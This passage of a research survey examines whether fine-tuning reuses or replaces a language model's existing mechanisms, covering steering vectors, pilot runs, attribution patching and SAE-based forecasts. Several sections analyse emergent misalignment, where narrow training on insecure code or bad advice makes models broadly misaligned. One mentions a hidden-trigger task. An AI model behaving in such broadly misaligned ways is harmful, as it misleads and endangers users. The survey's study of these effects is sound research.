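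A persona direction found before training is useful only if it still represents the persona afterwards. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this over much more training than ordinary fine-tuning involves. They extracted vectors for four traits from OLMo-3-7B at many points in pretraining and added them to the finished chat model. Vectors extracted after 0.22% of pretraining still steered the chat model, although their cosine similarity with the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

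The result mostly held in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that vectors for evil taken before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat model. The refusal direction that Du and colleagues took from a base model also had little effect on its chat version, so persistence varies by behaviour.

Trained vectors transfer less consistently. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, vectors trained on Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain that version got from its own vectors. The reverse transfer gave only 28%, and one transfer between Qwen models lowered accuracy. All of these tests show that a later model still responds to an old direction, but they don't show whether the later model's own behaviour depends on it.

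### Can a vector only amplify what exists?

Inferring reuse from steering requires assuming that a steering vector can strengthen features the network already has but cannot create new ones. Sinii and colleagues call this a "working assumption".

In principle this is false. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) froze a network's weights at random values and trained only the biases of its hidden units. They proved that a wide enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function. A strongly negative bias switches a unit off, so training the biases can select a useful smaller network from a large random one. A network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image-recognition tasks using the same random weights and a different set of biases for each task. On most tasks, it was about as accurate as a fully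 trained network.

If every possible selection of units counts as an existing mechanism, then all training of this kind is reuse by definition, and a forecast of reuse can never be wrong. This is a problem for the argument that the smaller network already existed before training.

Williams and colleagues' proof requires enormous widths, and ordinary steering does not adjust each hidden unit separately. Gröger and colleagues provide a more practical counterexample. Two of their benchmarks, a letter cipher and a table of word pairs, have arbitrary answers that no base model could know. Training one vector per layer worked as well as LoRA on both. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, these vectors contain about 40,000 numbers, or 80 kilobytes at 16 bits each, which is ample room to store a table, and the base model contributed only the ability to use it.

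They therefore count an ability as already present only if the vector also works on inputs outside its training data. A forecaster should do the same, but should also include held-out inputs that break any shortcut in the training data, because a vector can act as a wrapper.

Adding a constant vector can have effects that depend on the input. In the task with a hidden trigger, Wang and colleagues always added the same vector at the last token, yet the model behaved differently when the trigger was in the prompt. The behaviour disappeared when they restored part of the attention computation to what it had been in the base model. Apparently the vector caused existing attention heads to detect the trigger. This could count as reuse of those heads, but the vector does more than amplify a single feature.

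A steering vector may also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found that patching activations along a single direction could activate a dormant pathway through an MLP. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes whether this is an illusion, and shows that the original definition would also classify an obviously legitimate direction as illusory. Both papers' arguments concern patching, but forecasters face a similar risk with steering, which could succeed through a pathway that neither the base model nor the fully fine-tuned one relies on.

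### What steering failure shows

A base-derived vector's failure to steer the base model is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning will reuse the feature. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, for example, a base-derived vector for backtracking worked only in the reasoning model. Even the vector taken from the reasoning model, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the base-derived one, could not make the base model backtrack. The researchers computed the base-derived vector on text that the finished reasoning model had written, so it was not fully a forecast.

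Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, found a similar pattern for explaining by analogy. In seven pairs of base and chat models, every base model had a direction for it. Adding the vector had almost no effect on the Gemma-2 base models but some effect on the Qwen2.5 ones, whose pretraining had included instruction data. The base and chat directions were also more alike in Qwen (cosine similarity 0.94 to 0.97) than in Gemma (0.37 to 0.66). Instruction data is a plausible reason, though the two families differ in many other ways.

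Steering sometimes fails because of the method. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure could not extract one persona direction, but that the direction could be recovered from a related fine-tuned model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which steering failed on many behaviours at every layer and strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that some behaviours may not correspond to a single direction.

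A trained vector's failure is more informative, especially if LoRA succeeds on the same data, because it suggests that the task requires changes that depend on the input. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters that apply a different shift to each activation, and these came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average. They also prove that weight changes and activation changes can produce different functions. For example, fine-tuning an MLP can change what the MLP contributes without altering the information that bypasses it, while steering after that point changes both together.

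Fine-tuning can reuse a mechanism even when the task needs input-dependent changes. Suppose that the marking step in the letter counter responds only to *a* and treats *b* exactly like *c*. Adding the same numbers at every position cannot make that step distinguish *b* from *c*, so steering will fail. But fine-tuning can change a few weights in the marking step and keep the whole counting step. That is reuse by the definition used here, but the steering test would have predicted replacement.

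### Steering and measured reuse

No published study appears to have made a forecast from steering, run the full fine-tuning and then checked whether the old components carried the new behaviour. Gröger and colleagues compared directions and accuracy, and Venhoff and colleagues compared accuracy. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that different methods of steering refusal act through a shared circuit, but it compares these methods only with each other, so whether fine-tuning would use the same circuit is unknown.

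The proposed test on small models with known mechanisms could also cover steering if a researcher trained a steering vector before each full run and recorded its score on held-out inputs. Comparing it with a vector derived from the base model without training could show how much of the trained vector's forecasting accuracy comes from the training. The test would need to include tasks where steering is expected to give the wrong forecast, such as arbitrary tables that a vector can store and changes from *a* to *b* that it cannot make.

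## Short pilot runs and runs on smaller models

A developer can also test a planned fine-tuning run by first running it briefly or on a smaller model. These pilot runs use the real data and optimizer, so they can detect effects of the training settings that a probe or a kernel misses. They already forecast test scores well, but hardly anyone has used them to forecast mechanisms. Studies of models that become misaligned during training give some reason to doubt that a short or small pilot would be enough for that.

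### What each kind of pilot assumes

A short pilot assumes that the start of training shows where the rest is heading. Forecasting a score requires the curve to continue in a regular way, while forecasting a mechanism requires the components that gain influence in the first hundred steps to be the ones that produce the behaviour at the end. The letter counter could break this assumption. The model might first learn to add 1 to its old count, a small change that works on most of the training strings, and only later build a real counter for *b* to fix the remaining errors. A pilot that stopped before then would correctly find a wrapper but wrongly predict that the final model would use one.

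Piloting on a smaller model means assuming that both base models have corresponding mechanisms and that training changes them in the same way. If only the larger model already has a relevant ability, the smaller one may have to build a mechanism that the larger one can reuse. Training settings may not carry over either, since the same learning rate had different effects on the letter counter and the sorting model.

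### Forecasting test scores

Luo and colleagues' TuneAhead describes each planned run with 24 numbers. Fourteen come from the dataset, such as its size and its share of near-duplicates. The other ten come from a pilot of 100 training steps, and include how fast the loss falls and how much it fluctuates. A model made of decision trees learns from past runs to predict the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from these numbers. The table gives results for 370 held-out runs from a set of more than 1,300, all of which used LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

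| Method | What it uses | Error (points) | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stop extrapolation | Pilot's loss, extended in a straight line | 7.43 | 33% |
| Dataset features only | 14 dataset statistics | 3.50 | 49% |
| Pilot features only | 10 signals from the pilot | 3.38 | 56% |
| Early dynamics | Slope of the pilot's loss | 3.33 | 68% |
| ProxyLM | Scores of smaller models | 2.11 | 86% |
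| TuneAhead | All 24 features | 1.47 | 95% |

The error is the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. Scores varied so much between runs that always predicting the average would have given an error of about 17 points, judging by the share of variance each method explained. Predicting from the slope of the pilot's loss gave less than half the error of straight-line extrapolation, so early-stop extrapolation seems to do badly more because it assumes a straight line than because the pilot is short. Doubling the pilot to 200 steps increased the time from about 8 minutes to about 12 but hardly improved TuneAhead's accuracy.

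ProxyLM, which relies on smaller models, came second. It also came second on two other base models, where all the methods were less accurate. TuneAhead's error was 5.02 points on Llama-3-8B and 3.75 on Qwen2-0.5B, even after Luo and colleagues had trained a new predictor for each on several hundred runs. Someone with a new kind of model and no past runs could not expect an error as low as 1.47.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts on 682 public training runs from many projects, covering pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each forecast used the first 20% of a run's curve, its settings and some of its code to predict the rest of the curve. A skill score of 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 means it is perfect. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting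 method 0.62. On reinforcement learning rewards, which are noisier, the corresponding scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a set of runs differing by a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training. A pilot that stops at that point cannot show the change's effect, and picking whichever run was ahead then identified the better one in 46% of pairs. A forecaster who knows about the change can still account for it, and two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, got all 36 pairs right after reading a description of it.

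### When a longer pilot is worth running

*A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* splits the expected squared error of the best possible forecast into two parts:

error after c pilot steps ≈ floor + K c^(−α)

The floor is the uncertainty that would remain even after watching the whole run. The second part comes from seeing only the beginning of the run. K sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the pilot gets longer. Doubling the pilot's length halves this part if α is 1, but reduces it by only 16% if α is 0.25.

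The best length also depends on the price of a step. If each step costs λ, and γ converts cost into an equivalent amount of error, the pilot should stop at

c* = (αK / γλ)^(1/(α + 1))

For example, with K = 100 and γλ = 0.01, the best length is 100 steps if α is 1 and about 520 if α is 0.25. The framework sorts tasks into three regimes.

| Regime | Uncertainty about the outcome | Example | Value of a longer pilot |
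|---|---|---|---|
| Static-sufficient | Mostly gone at once | Sentiment of film reviews | Low, since the dataset and base model almost settle the result |
| Dynamic-critical | Low floor, slow decline | School maths problems | High |
| Noise-dominant | High floor | Data with many wrong labels | Low, since the error stays large anyway |

To test this, the researchers made 1,500 runs for each task and pilot length, changing only random factors such as the order of the data. At 25 steps, their method put 69% of tasks in the same regime as when it was fitted to all the pilot lengths. Agreement rose to 90% at 100 steps and stayed there at 200. The classification became stable, but it may not be correct, because both sides of the comparison came from the same method. The researchers also used the spread between runs as a proxy for forecasting error, which they did not observe directly.

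The formula describes a stretch of training in which random noise gradually averages out. According to the paper, early training can include abrupt changes that no single law of this kind describes. A switch between mechanisms could be such a change, so a pilot run of the length this formula gives could be long enough to forecast the score but too short to forecast the mechanism.

### A trend across sizes can reverse within one size

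Larger models usually predict text better and also perform better after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether text prediction can forecast fine-tuned performance among models of the same size. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining with different objectives and data, then fine-tuned all of them on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs, they tried to predict which variant would do better after fine-tuning.

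Perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, predicted the right variant in only 33% to 38% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. This is probably partly because some variants had learned to fill in missing passages, which can help with fine-tuning but isn't measured by ordinary perplexity. The best simple indicator was the model's score on question answering with retrieved documents and a few examples in the prompt, which was right in 70% to 77% of pairs. A classifier that combined five indicators was right 73% to 75% of the time on held-out variants. It did little better than guessing on the most closely matched fifth of pairs, but was right about 90% of the time on the most different fifth.

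This is a reason not to fit a trend across model sizes from pilots on a few smaller models and then apply it to a model that also differs in its pretraining. Zeng and colleagues studied scores, but there is no obvious reason why forecasts of mechanism would be more reliable.

### Changes that come late in training

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied candidate for an abrupt change during fine-tuning. It is the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples such as insecure code. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that training even a single rank-1 LoRA could cause it, and that the model passed through a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. A pilot run that ended before such a transition could miss it.

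Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using risky financial advice. They followed the direction of the LoRA's vectors through training. If v(t) is one of these vectors at step t, they computed

cosine similarity of v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

This measure is −1 when the vector keeps moving in the same direction and +1 when it reverses. It spiked near step 200 in the first phase of training, but not in later phases, and the spike did not coincide with the onset of misalignment. The test is weaker than it could be because the researchers compared the path of the rank-1 LoRA with misalignment scores from rank-32 runs. Misaligned models also seemed to recover suddenly, after only 40 examples of good advice, but this was mostly an effect of answer length. It largely disappeared when the researchers made the good answers about as short as the bad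 ones.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that in most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment grew smoothly as the training loss fell, roughly with the logarithm of the loss. None of the learning-rate schedules tested produced a run that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed much better aligned. If this holds more generally, a pilot run that can predict the final loss can also predict much of the misalignment. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, so some of that variation was predictable without a pilot run.

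Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, provide the best evidence on timing. They trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Seven of the runs became significantly misaligned. In those seven, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came between steps 8 and 36, by which point the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. An eight-step pilot, a fifth of the full run, would have shown no significant misalignment in any of the seven.

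In DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment held steady until step 8 and then fell sharply. Checkpoints were only about every five steps, so it is hard to tell whether alignment fell all at once or quickly over a few steps. The evidence that misalignment can come late is therefore stronger than the evidence that it comes abruptly. Misalignment does not always come late, though. In models trained on reckless medical advice, it appeared after 39% of the task on average.

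A single pilot run may mispredict the order of events in training, because that order can change between two runs of the same model. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was already getting worse on a test of truthfulness after step 3, when it had learned 6% of the coding task. In another run, which differed only in its random seed, truthfulness held until step 20, when the model had learned the whole task.

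The loss curve may not show an abrupt change in the model. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how models rank the correct word against close alternatives. In all five architectures tested, this measure changed abruptly after about four passes through the data, while the loss fell smoothly. At a quarter of the learning rate, the change did not happen within ten passes. The measure is the paper's own, so it is unclear how much can be inferred about circuits from the result.

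None of these studies shows whether training replaced a mechanism. A behaviour can appear suddenly when a slowly growing effect crosses a threshold, and He et al. found that a circuit can change while behaviour stays the same.

### Do small models show what large ones will do?

Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models of very different sizes, so pilots on small models may help predict it in larger ones. Fine-tuning on medical advice misaligned all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models, which ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. A pilot on a small model would have correctly predicted the effect but underestimated its strength, which had a correlation of 0.90 with model size.

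With insecure code, a pilot on a small model would have been misleading. Only the two models that had more than 200 billion parameters and had already been post-trained became misaligned in both runs. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs, and the smallest models hardly changed. The 2025 work that Schreiber and Goldstein review shows a similar difference within one model family. Chua and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on medical data gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion version.

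A small model may fail to show the behaviour because it lacks the mechanism, because it has the mechanism but training doesn't use it, or because the effect is too weak to detect. Behavioural scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, but measurements inside the small model might.

The timing of a mechanism can differ even between models of the same size. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about 1 billion parameters through pretraining. In every model, the attention heads that continue repeated text formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. Heads that mostly attend to the first token of the text formed later, at points that varied about tenfold between models. A pilot run might therefore be a good guide to one mechanism and a poor guide to another in the same model.

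### What a mechanistic pilot would record

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* comes fairly close to such a pilot. It extracts a circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints along the way. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model learning arithmetic and related tasks, fewer components and edges entered or left the circuit between later checkpoints than between early ones. Edges changed two to three times as much as components.

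If circuits usually settle early in fine-tuning, a short pilot run might predict the final mechanism. But later changes may be smaller because the learning rate shrinks, as is common in fine-tuning, and many small changes in the same direction can still add up. The study describes how the circuits changed but doesn't use early checkpoints to forecast the final one. It also looks at models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, but these come from other model families, so it cannot isolate the effect of size.

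A pilot designed to forecast mechanism would need to record at least the following at each checkpoint:

- the model's accuracy on the new task, including inputs that break any shortcut in the training data
- how much of the new behaviour depends on the base model's old components, measured with activation patching as proposed for the letter counter
- the same measurement on a second sample of prompts, to show how much of any change is noise
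- whether the old ability is still there, which reverse fine-tuning on a copy can test

The second measurement is hard to interpret at the start, when there is hardly any new behaviour to attribute. Attributing half of a 2% gain in accuracy means little, so the pilot has to record the size of the gain along with the share. It would also need several random seeds, given how much the two runs of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base differed.

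The forecaster would then predict the old components' share at the end of the full run. Zhao and colleagues' skill score suggests a way to grade this:

skill = 1 − Σ |forecast − final share| / Σ |share at the end of the pilot − final share|

Both sums include every test run. Suppose the old counter produces 80% of the new behaviour when the pilot ends, the forecast for the full run is 50%, and the measured result is 40%. The forecast misses by 10 points, and assuming no further change misses by 40, so the skill on this run alone is 0.75. The errors should be summed before dividing because many runs may barely change after the pilot. Assuming no change gives tiny errors on those runs, and dividing by them one run at a time would produce ratios large enough to dominate the score. Leaving those runs out would be worse, since stable reuse is one of the outcomes to forecast. A second baseline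 should predict the final share from the loss curve alone. If it is as accurate as the forecast, there is no need to look inside the model.

Forecasting from a small model to a large one requires a description that fits both. A particular head in a small model has no obvious counterpart in a large one, but researchers can compare how much of the fine-tuned behavior comes from old components, what role a group of heads plays, or how far through the layers the computation happens. They could fine-tune three sizes from one model family on many tasks, forecast these properties for a fourth, larger size, and test whether the forecasts are more accurate than assuming it will match the largest of the three. Each size should reach a similar training loss, or differences in how far training has gone will look like effects of model size.

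No published study appears to have used runs on smaller models to predict whether fine-tuning a larger model will reuse or replace a mechanism. The nearest attempt to predict this from early steps within one model is by Chen and colleagues, who used a one-percent run to extrapolate circuits. The next section covers their work.

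## Direct forecasts of which components fine-tuning will change

Three methods from 2026 forecast what fine-tuning will change inside a model, and their developers checked the forecasts against the trained model. Chen and colleagues rank components by how much they will matter after training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, predict which SAE features will shift, and Konrad (2026), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Recruitment from Base-Model Gate Geometry*, predicts which MLP neurons training will recruit. The pilot runs in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, by contrast, forecast only scores. The three internal forecasting methods all beat chance easily, but they predict where changes will occur, not whether the old mechanism will produce the new behaviour.

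### Estimating every component's effect at once

Chen and colleagues build on attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. Suppose one prompt ends "John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary, and another ends "Mary gave a book to", where the answer is John. Activation patching copies a component's activation from the first prompt into a run on the second and measures how far the answer moves towards Mary. Each component needs a separate run, which takes too long in a large model with thousands of components.

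Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces all those runs with three passes. The model processes each prompt once, and a backward pass through the second run gives the gradient of the preference with respect to every activation. The estimated effect of patching a component is then

effect ≈ (a₁ − a₂) · ∂m/∂a

where a₁ and a₂ are the component's activations in the two runs and m is the preference for Mary over John. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

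Attribution patching assumes that the effect changes linearly with the activation, and its estimate can be badly wrong when it doesn't. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared it with activation patching on 14 model-task combinations. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names was the seventh most important for the task above, but attribution patching ranked it 27th.

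How well the two methods agree also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between them in one robot-control model. A few components can cause most of the error. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of it.

Nanda recommends attribution patching for finding candidates to test with slower methods. Chen and colleagues use it to make their forecast and to measure the circuit in the fine-tuned model, so a component that it always underrates will be missing from both.

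### Extrapolating from one percent of the data

*Navigating by Old Maps* found that a ranking made with the base model alone may omit components that become important only during training. Chen and colleagues try to correct for this with a pilot run. They train on 1% of the data for one pass, at 1% of the normal learning rate, and record the change in the weights, Δθ. They then assume that full training will move the weights in the same direction, K times as far.

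Let E(θ) be a component's effect with the base model's weights θ, estimated by attribution patching, and let S(θ) be the gradient of E with respect to the weights. The forecast is

E(after training) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Half the term in brackets is the average of the gradients at the start and at the extrapolated end. The right K isn't known beforehand, so the method draws ten values at random from a range, averages the ten forecasts, and ranks the components by the result.

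An invented example with two heads and K = 50 shows how the ranking can change:

| | Effect in base model | Change per pilot-sized step, start | Change per pilot-sized step, end | Effect after pilot | Forecast effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.401 | 0.45 |
| Head B | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.62 |

Head A has a much larger effect than head B in the base model and after the pilot, but the forecast ranks head B first because head B's effect is growing faster.

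Since S is the gradient of E, integrating S exactly along the straight path would give the component's effect in a model with weights θ + KΔθ. A researcher could therefore run attribution patching on a model with those weights. This would be a useful baseline because it makes the same assumption about training but doesn't use the averaging formula. Chen and colleagues instead compare their method with attribution patching on the base and pilot models.

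The method also replaces part of S, a second derivative that takes a lot of computing, with the difference between the pilot's gradients and the base model's. This shortcut predicted the fine-tuned model's circuits more accurately than the exact derivative did, which suggests that the method does not work for quite the reasons given in its derivation.

### Five more components out of fifty

The main test used Mistral-7B and four tasks: continuing a repeated pattern, choosing "he" or "she", naming the recipient in a sentence, and filling in a parameter name in a program's documentation. For each task, Chen and colleagues took the 50 components (weight matrices in attention heads or MLPs) with the largest forecast effects and counted how many were also in the top 50 of the fully fine-tuned model.

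| Task | Base model's ranking | Pilot model's ranking | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pattern | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| "He" or "she" | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| Naming the recipient | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Parameter name | 24% | 22% | 28% |

Mistral-7B has more than 2,000 such components, so two random lists of 50 would overlap by less than 2.5% on average. All three rankings are far better than chance. The base model's ranking is a more useful baseline. Its overlap averages 21%, against 31% for the forecast, so the forecast includes about five more of the right components out of 50. The results for single weights are similar, with 30% to 34% for the forecast and 20% to 26% for the base model.

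Whether 31% is a good result depends on how much the top 50 would overlap between two full fine-tuning runs that differed only in random seed. Chen and colleagues do not report this overlap, which is the ceiling in the adjusted score defined earlier. With a ceiling of 50%, the forecast would score (31 − 21) / (50 − 21), or about 0.34. With a ceiling of 100%, it would score 0.13. They report that their forecasts were stable when they varied the random choices in the method, with rank correlations of at least 0.83, but this shows neither that the forecasts are accurate nor how much the fine-tuned circuit itself varies.

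Overlap among the top 50 components may also be the wrong measure. In the forecasts, the top ten components account for nearly 90% of the total effect of the top 1,000. A method that identified only those ten would have an overlap of 20%, the same as a method that identified only ten of the other forty. Weighting each component by its effect in the fine-tuned model would distinguish the two methods.

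Another result suggests that the ranking reflects growth more than final importance. Even for the highest-ranked components, the extrapolated change was at least ten times the effect in the base model. A component that was important before training and remained equally important would have almost no extrapolated change, so it could rank low. This is a serious drawback for forecasting reuse, which requires identifying such components.

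### Settings chosen with the finished model

The forecast for a given task uses only the base model and the pilot, but Chen and colleagues chose its settings by looking at fully fine-tuned models. To find a good range for K, they tried values from 0 to 100 and checked which gave the most overlap with the fine-tuned model. They chose the size of the pilot the same way, using the recipient-naming task, which is one of the four tasks in the table. The forecasts in the table were therefore partly fitted to the results they were supposed to predict.

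In the search, the best values of K were between 10 and 80 when the base model's accuracy was near zero, and between 0 and 10 when it already did fairly well. This pattern could be tested on new tasks. Chen and colleagues also trained a small predictor to choose K from the base model's activations at the middle or last layer. Forecasts using its choices had overlaps of 30% to 34% on three tasks, about the same as averaging over ten values of K. But they trained the predictor on overlaps with fully fine-tuned models, so its accuracy also needs to be tested on tasks left out of its training.

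The method is meant for tasks that the base model cannot yet do, where the base model's own ranking should be a poor guide. Yet Mistral-7B already did at least three of the four tasks in the table fairly well. On true/false logic and arithmetic, where it started near zero, the forecasts had overlaps of about 30%, but Chen and colleagues give no comparable figures for the base model's ranking.

The reference model for arithmetic may have been poor as well. In one set of experiments, full fine-tuning scored only 15.7% on arithmetic questions with seven options, where guessing would score about 14%. If the reference came from a similar run, its top 50 components would be weak evidence of how a model does arithmetic.

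Better training results are also weak evidence that the forecast is accurate. Chen and colleagues used each ranking to decide which components should get more trainable parameters in a LoRA run. On arithmetic, accuracy was 100% with their forecast, 99.6% with the pilot model's ranking and 83.5% with the base model's. The pilot model's ranking was almost as useful for training as the forecast, even though it was no better than the base model's at predicting which components would matter on the four tasks in the table.

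### When the first steps point the wrong way

A small pilot run shows the direction in which the weights first move, but training often changes direction later. One reason is that training can change a model's output faster than the features behind it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slow drift in a model's representations. In one of its idealised models, the features are fixed and only the final layer trains. In that case, the first update to the layer is proportional to how much the fine-tuning data change the probabilities of the possible answers.

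If real training begins in a similar way, a one-percent pilot would mostly record changes near the output. Multiplying those changes by 50 would not reveal a circuit that forms later, such as a new counter for *b* in the letter counter.

In the one case that Chen and colleagues studied closely, forecasts from a pilot on 1% of the data overlapped more with the fine-tuned model than forecasts from 10% or 20%. Pilots on one or two examples gave erratic results. Chen and colleagues argue that a small step leaves more freedom to extrapolate and picks up less noise, but the values of K may also have suited small steps and extrapolated too far from larger ones. In either case, K has to be balanced against the length of the pilot, and a different optimizer or a much longer run would require finding that balance again.

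All the tasks also had one-token answers. Fine-tuning a chat or reasoning model changes how it writes hundreds of tokens, and Chen and colleagues say that extending the method to such cases is an unsolved problem.

### Using a prompt to predict which features will shift

Zhang and colleagues need no pilot run. They rely on the similarity between learning from a prompt and learning from supervised fine-tuning, which earlier experiments on elicitation suggest is strongest early in training. They run a training question through the base model on its own, then again with two solved training examples in front of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns both sets of activations into features, and the method picks the 100 features that change most:

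D = the 100 features j with the largest average of [hⱼ(examples, x) − hⱼ(x)]²

Here hⱼ is the strength of feature j, and the average is over the training questions x. The forecast is that fine-tuning will shift the same features.

They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions and applying the same SAE to the fine-tuned model. Of the 100 features that had shifted most, 57 were on the forecast list. The overlap was 62 for a model trained on code and 57 for one trained on conversations about health. The SAE has 28,672 features, so chance would give an overlap of about 0.35 features.

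Chance is easy to beat here because most features have nothing to do with mathematics. Zhang and colleagues had a language model label the features on the forecast list, and it classed 93% as mathematical. It is easy to guess that training on mathematics would shift such features. But if there were 2,000 mathematical features, picking 100 of them at random would give only about five hits, so the topic alone probably does not explain the 57 hits. A harder baseline would be the 100 features most active on the training problems, with no examples in the prompt.

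Some evidence suggests that the forecast features matter for the task. Zhang and colleagues froze the model and trained only small added layers that read 3,000 of these features at each of five points. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 74.7% to 76.9%, while using random features lowered it slightly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 81.3%, so new connections from existing features produced about a third of the full gain. The rest may depend on other features, or on changes these small layers could not make.

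### From shifted features to changes in performance

The features also feed into a forecast of behaviour, the SAE-based transferability score (STS). It estimates how much training on one subject will affect another. One version adds up how active the forecast features are on questions from the other subject:

STS(activation) = average over questions z of Σ hⱼ(z), for j in D

The other version adds up how much the features change when solved examples from that subject come before the question:

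STS(prompt) = average over questions z of Σ [hⱼ(examples, z) − hⱼ(z)]², for j in D

The table shows the correlation between each score and the actual change in accuracy across subjects in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, after fine-tuning on the mathematics problems.

| Model | Activation version | Prompt version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.78 |
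| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Five of the six correlations are above 0.7. For Qwen, simply measuring how similar the model's activations were on the two subjects gave a correlation of only 0.11, so choosing the right features seems to help a lot.

However, Zhang and colleagues tested the score only on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. Leaving out the middle cases usually makes a correlation look stronger, and nobody could choose the subjects this way before training. The score also predicts the size of a change but not its direction. That mattered little in these runs because accuracy fell on nearly every subject. Llama's accuracy, for instance, fell by 12 points on engineering questions and by 0.4 on biology. A developer who expected some subjects to improve would need another method to tell which.

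The method did much worse with reinforcement learning. The features that changed in the prompt overlapped much less with those that changed in training, and the score correlated only weakly with performance. When Zhang and colleagues used the features that had actually shifted, the correlation became strong again, so the failure was in forecasting the features. They suggest that the solved examples cause this, because reinforcement learning does not train the model to copy given solutions. The limitation matters because steering experiments by Venhoff and colleagues suggest that reuse is most common with reinforcement learning.

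### What a dictionary of old features can miss

An SAE trained on the base model has a fixed dictionary of that model's features, so it has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning creates. If the new feature points partly along old ones, that part shows up as a change in the old features. Any part the dictionary doesn't cover ends up in the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce.

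Zhang and colleagues used the same dictionary for the forecast and for measuring the result. A completely new feature could not appear on either list, so the overlap of 57% says nothing about whether fine-tuning created any. A model that had built a new mechanism could still show excellent overlap among its old features. One way to check is to take the change in activations caused by fine-tuning, Δh, and the part of it that the SAE reproduces, Δĥ, and compute

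share missed = ‖Δh − Δĥ‖² / ‖Δh‖²

A high share would suggest that the dictionary leaves out much of what changed. The missing part could still be old, because SAEs also miss many features that the base model already has. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. When some features were more common than others, the best design recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Zhang and colleagues used a different design, but their SAEs were trained on general text, where features that matter only for a narrow task are likely to be rare.

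Researchers usually look for new features by training a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary fitted to the activations of the base and fine-tuned models at once. Crosscoders can miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sets aside part of the dictionary for features that the two models do not share, and found a feature behind the trained behaviour in all ten models tested. Earlier crosscoder methods did so in at most six. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake, listing a feature as exclusive to the chat model when other dictionary entries represent it in the base model.

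A crosscoder requires the fine-tuned model, so it can check a forecast but cannot make one. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens' worth of activations from the models before and after fine-tuning. They use "predicting the side effects" to mean inferring which abilities fine-tuning has already affected, without running benchmarks.

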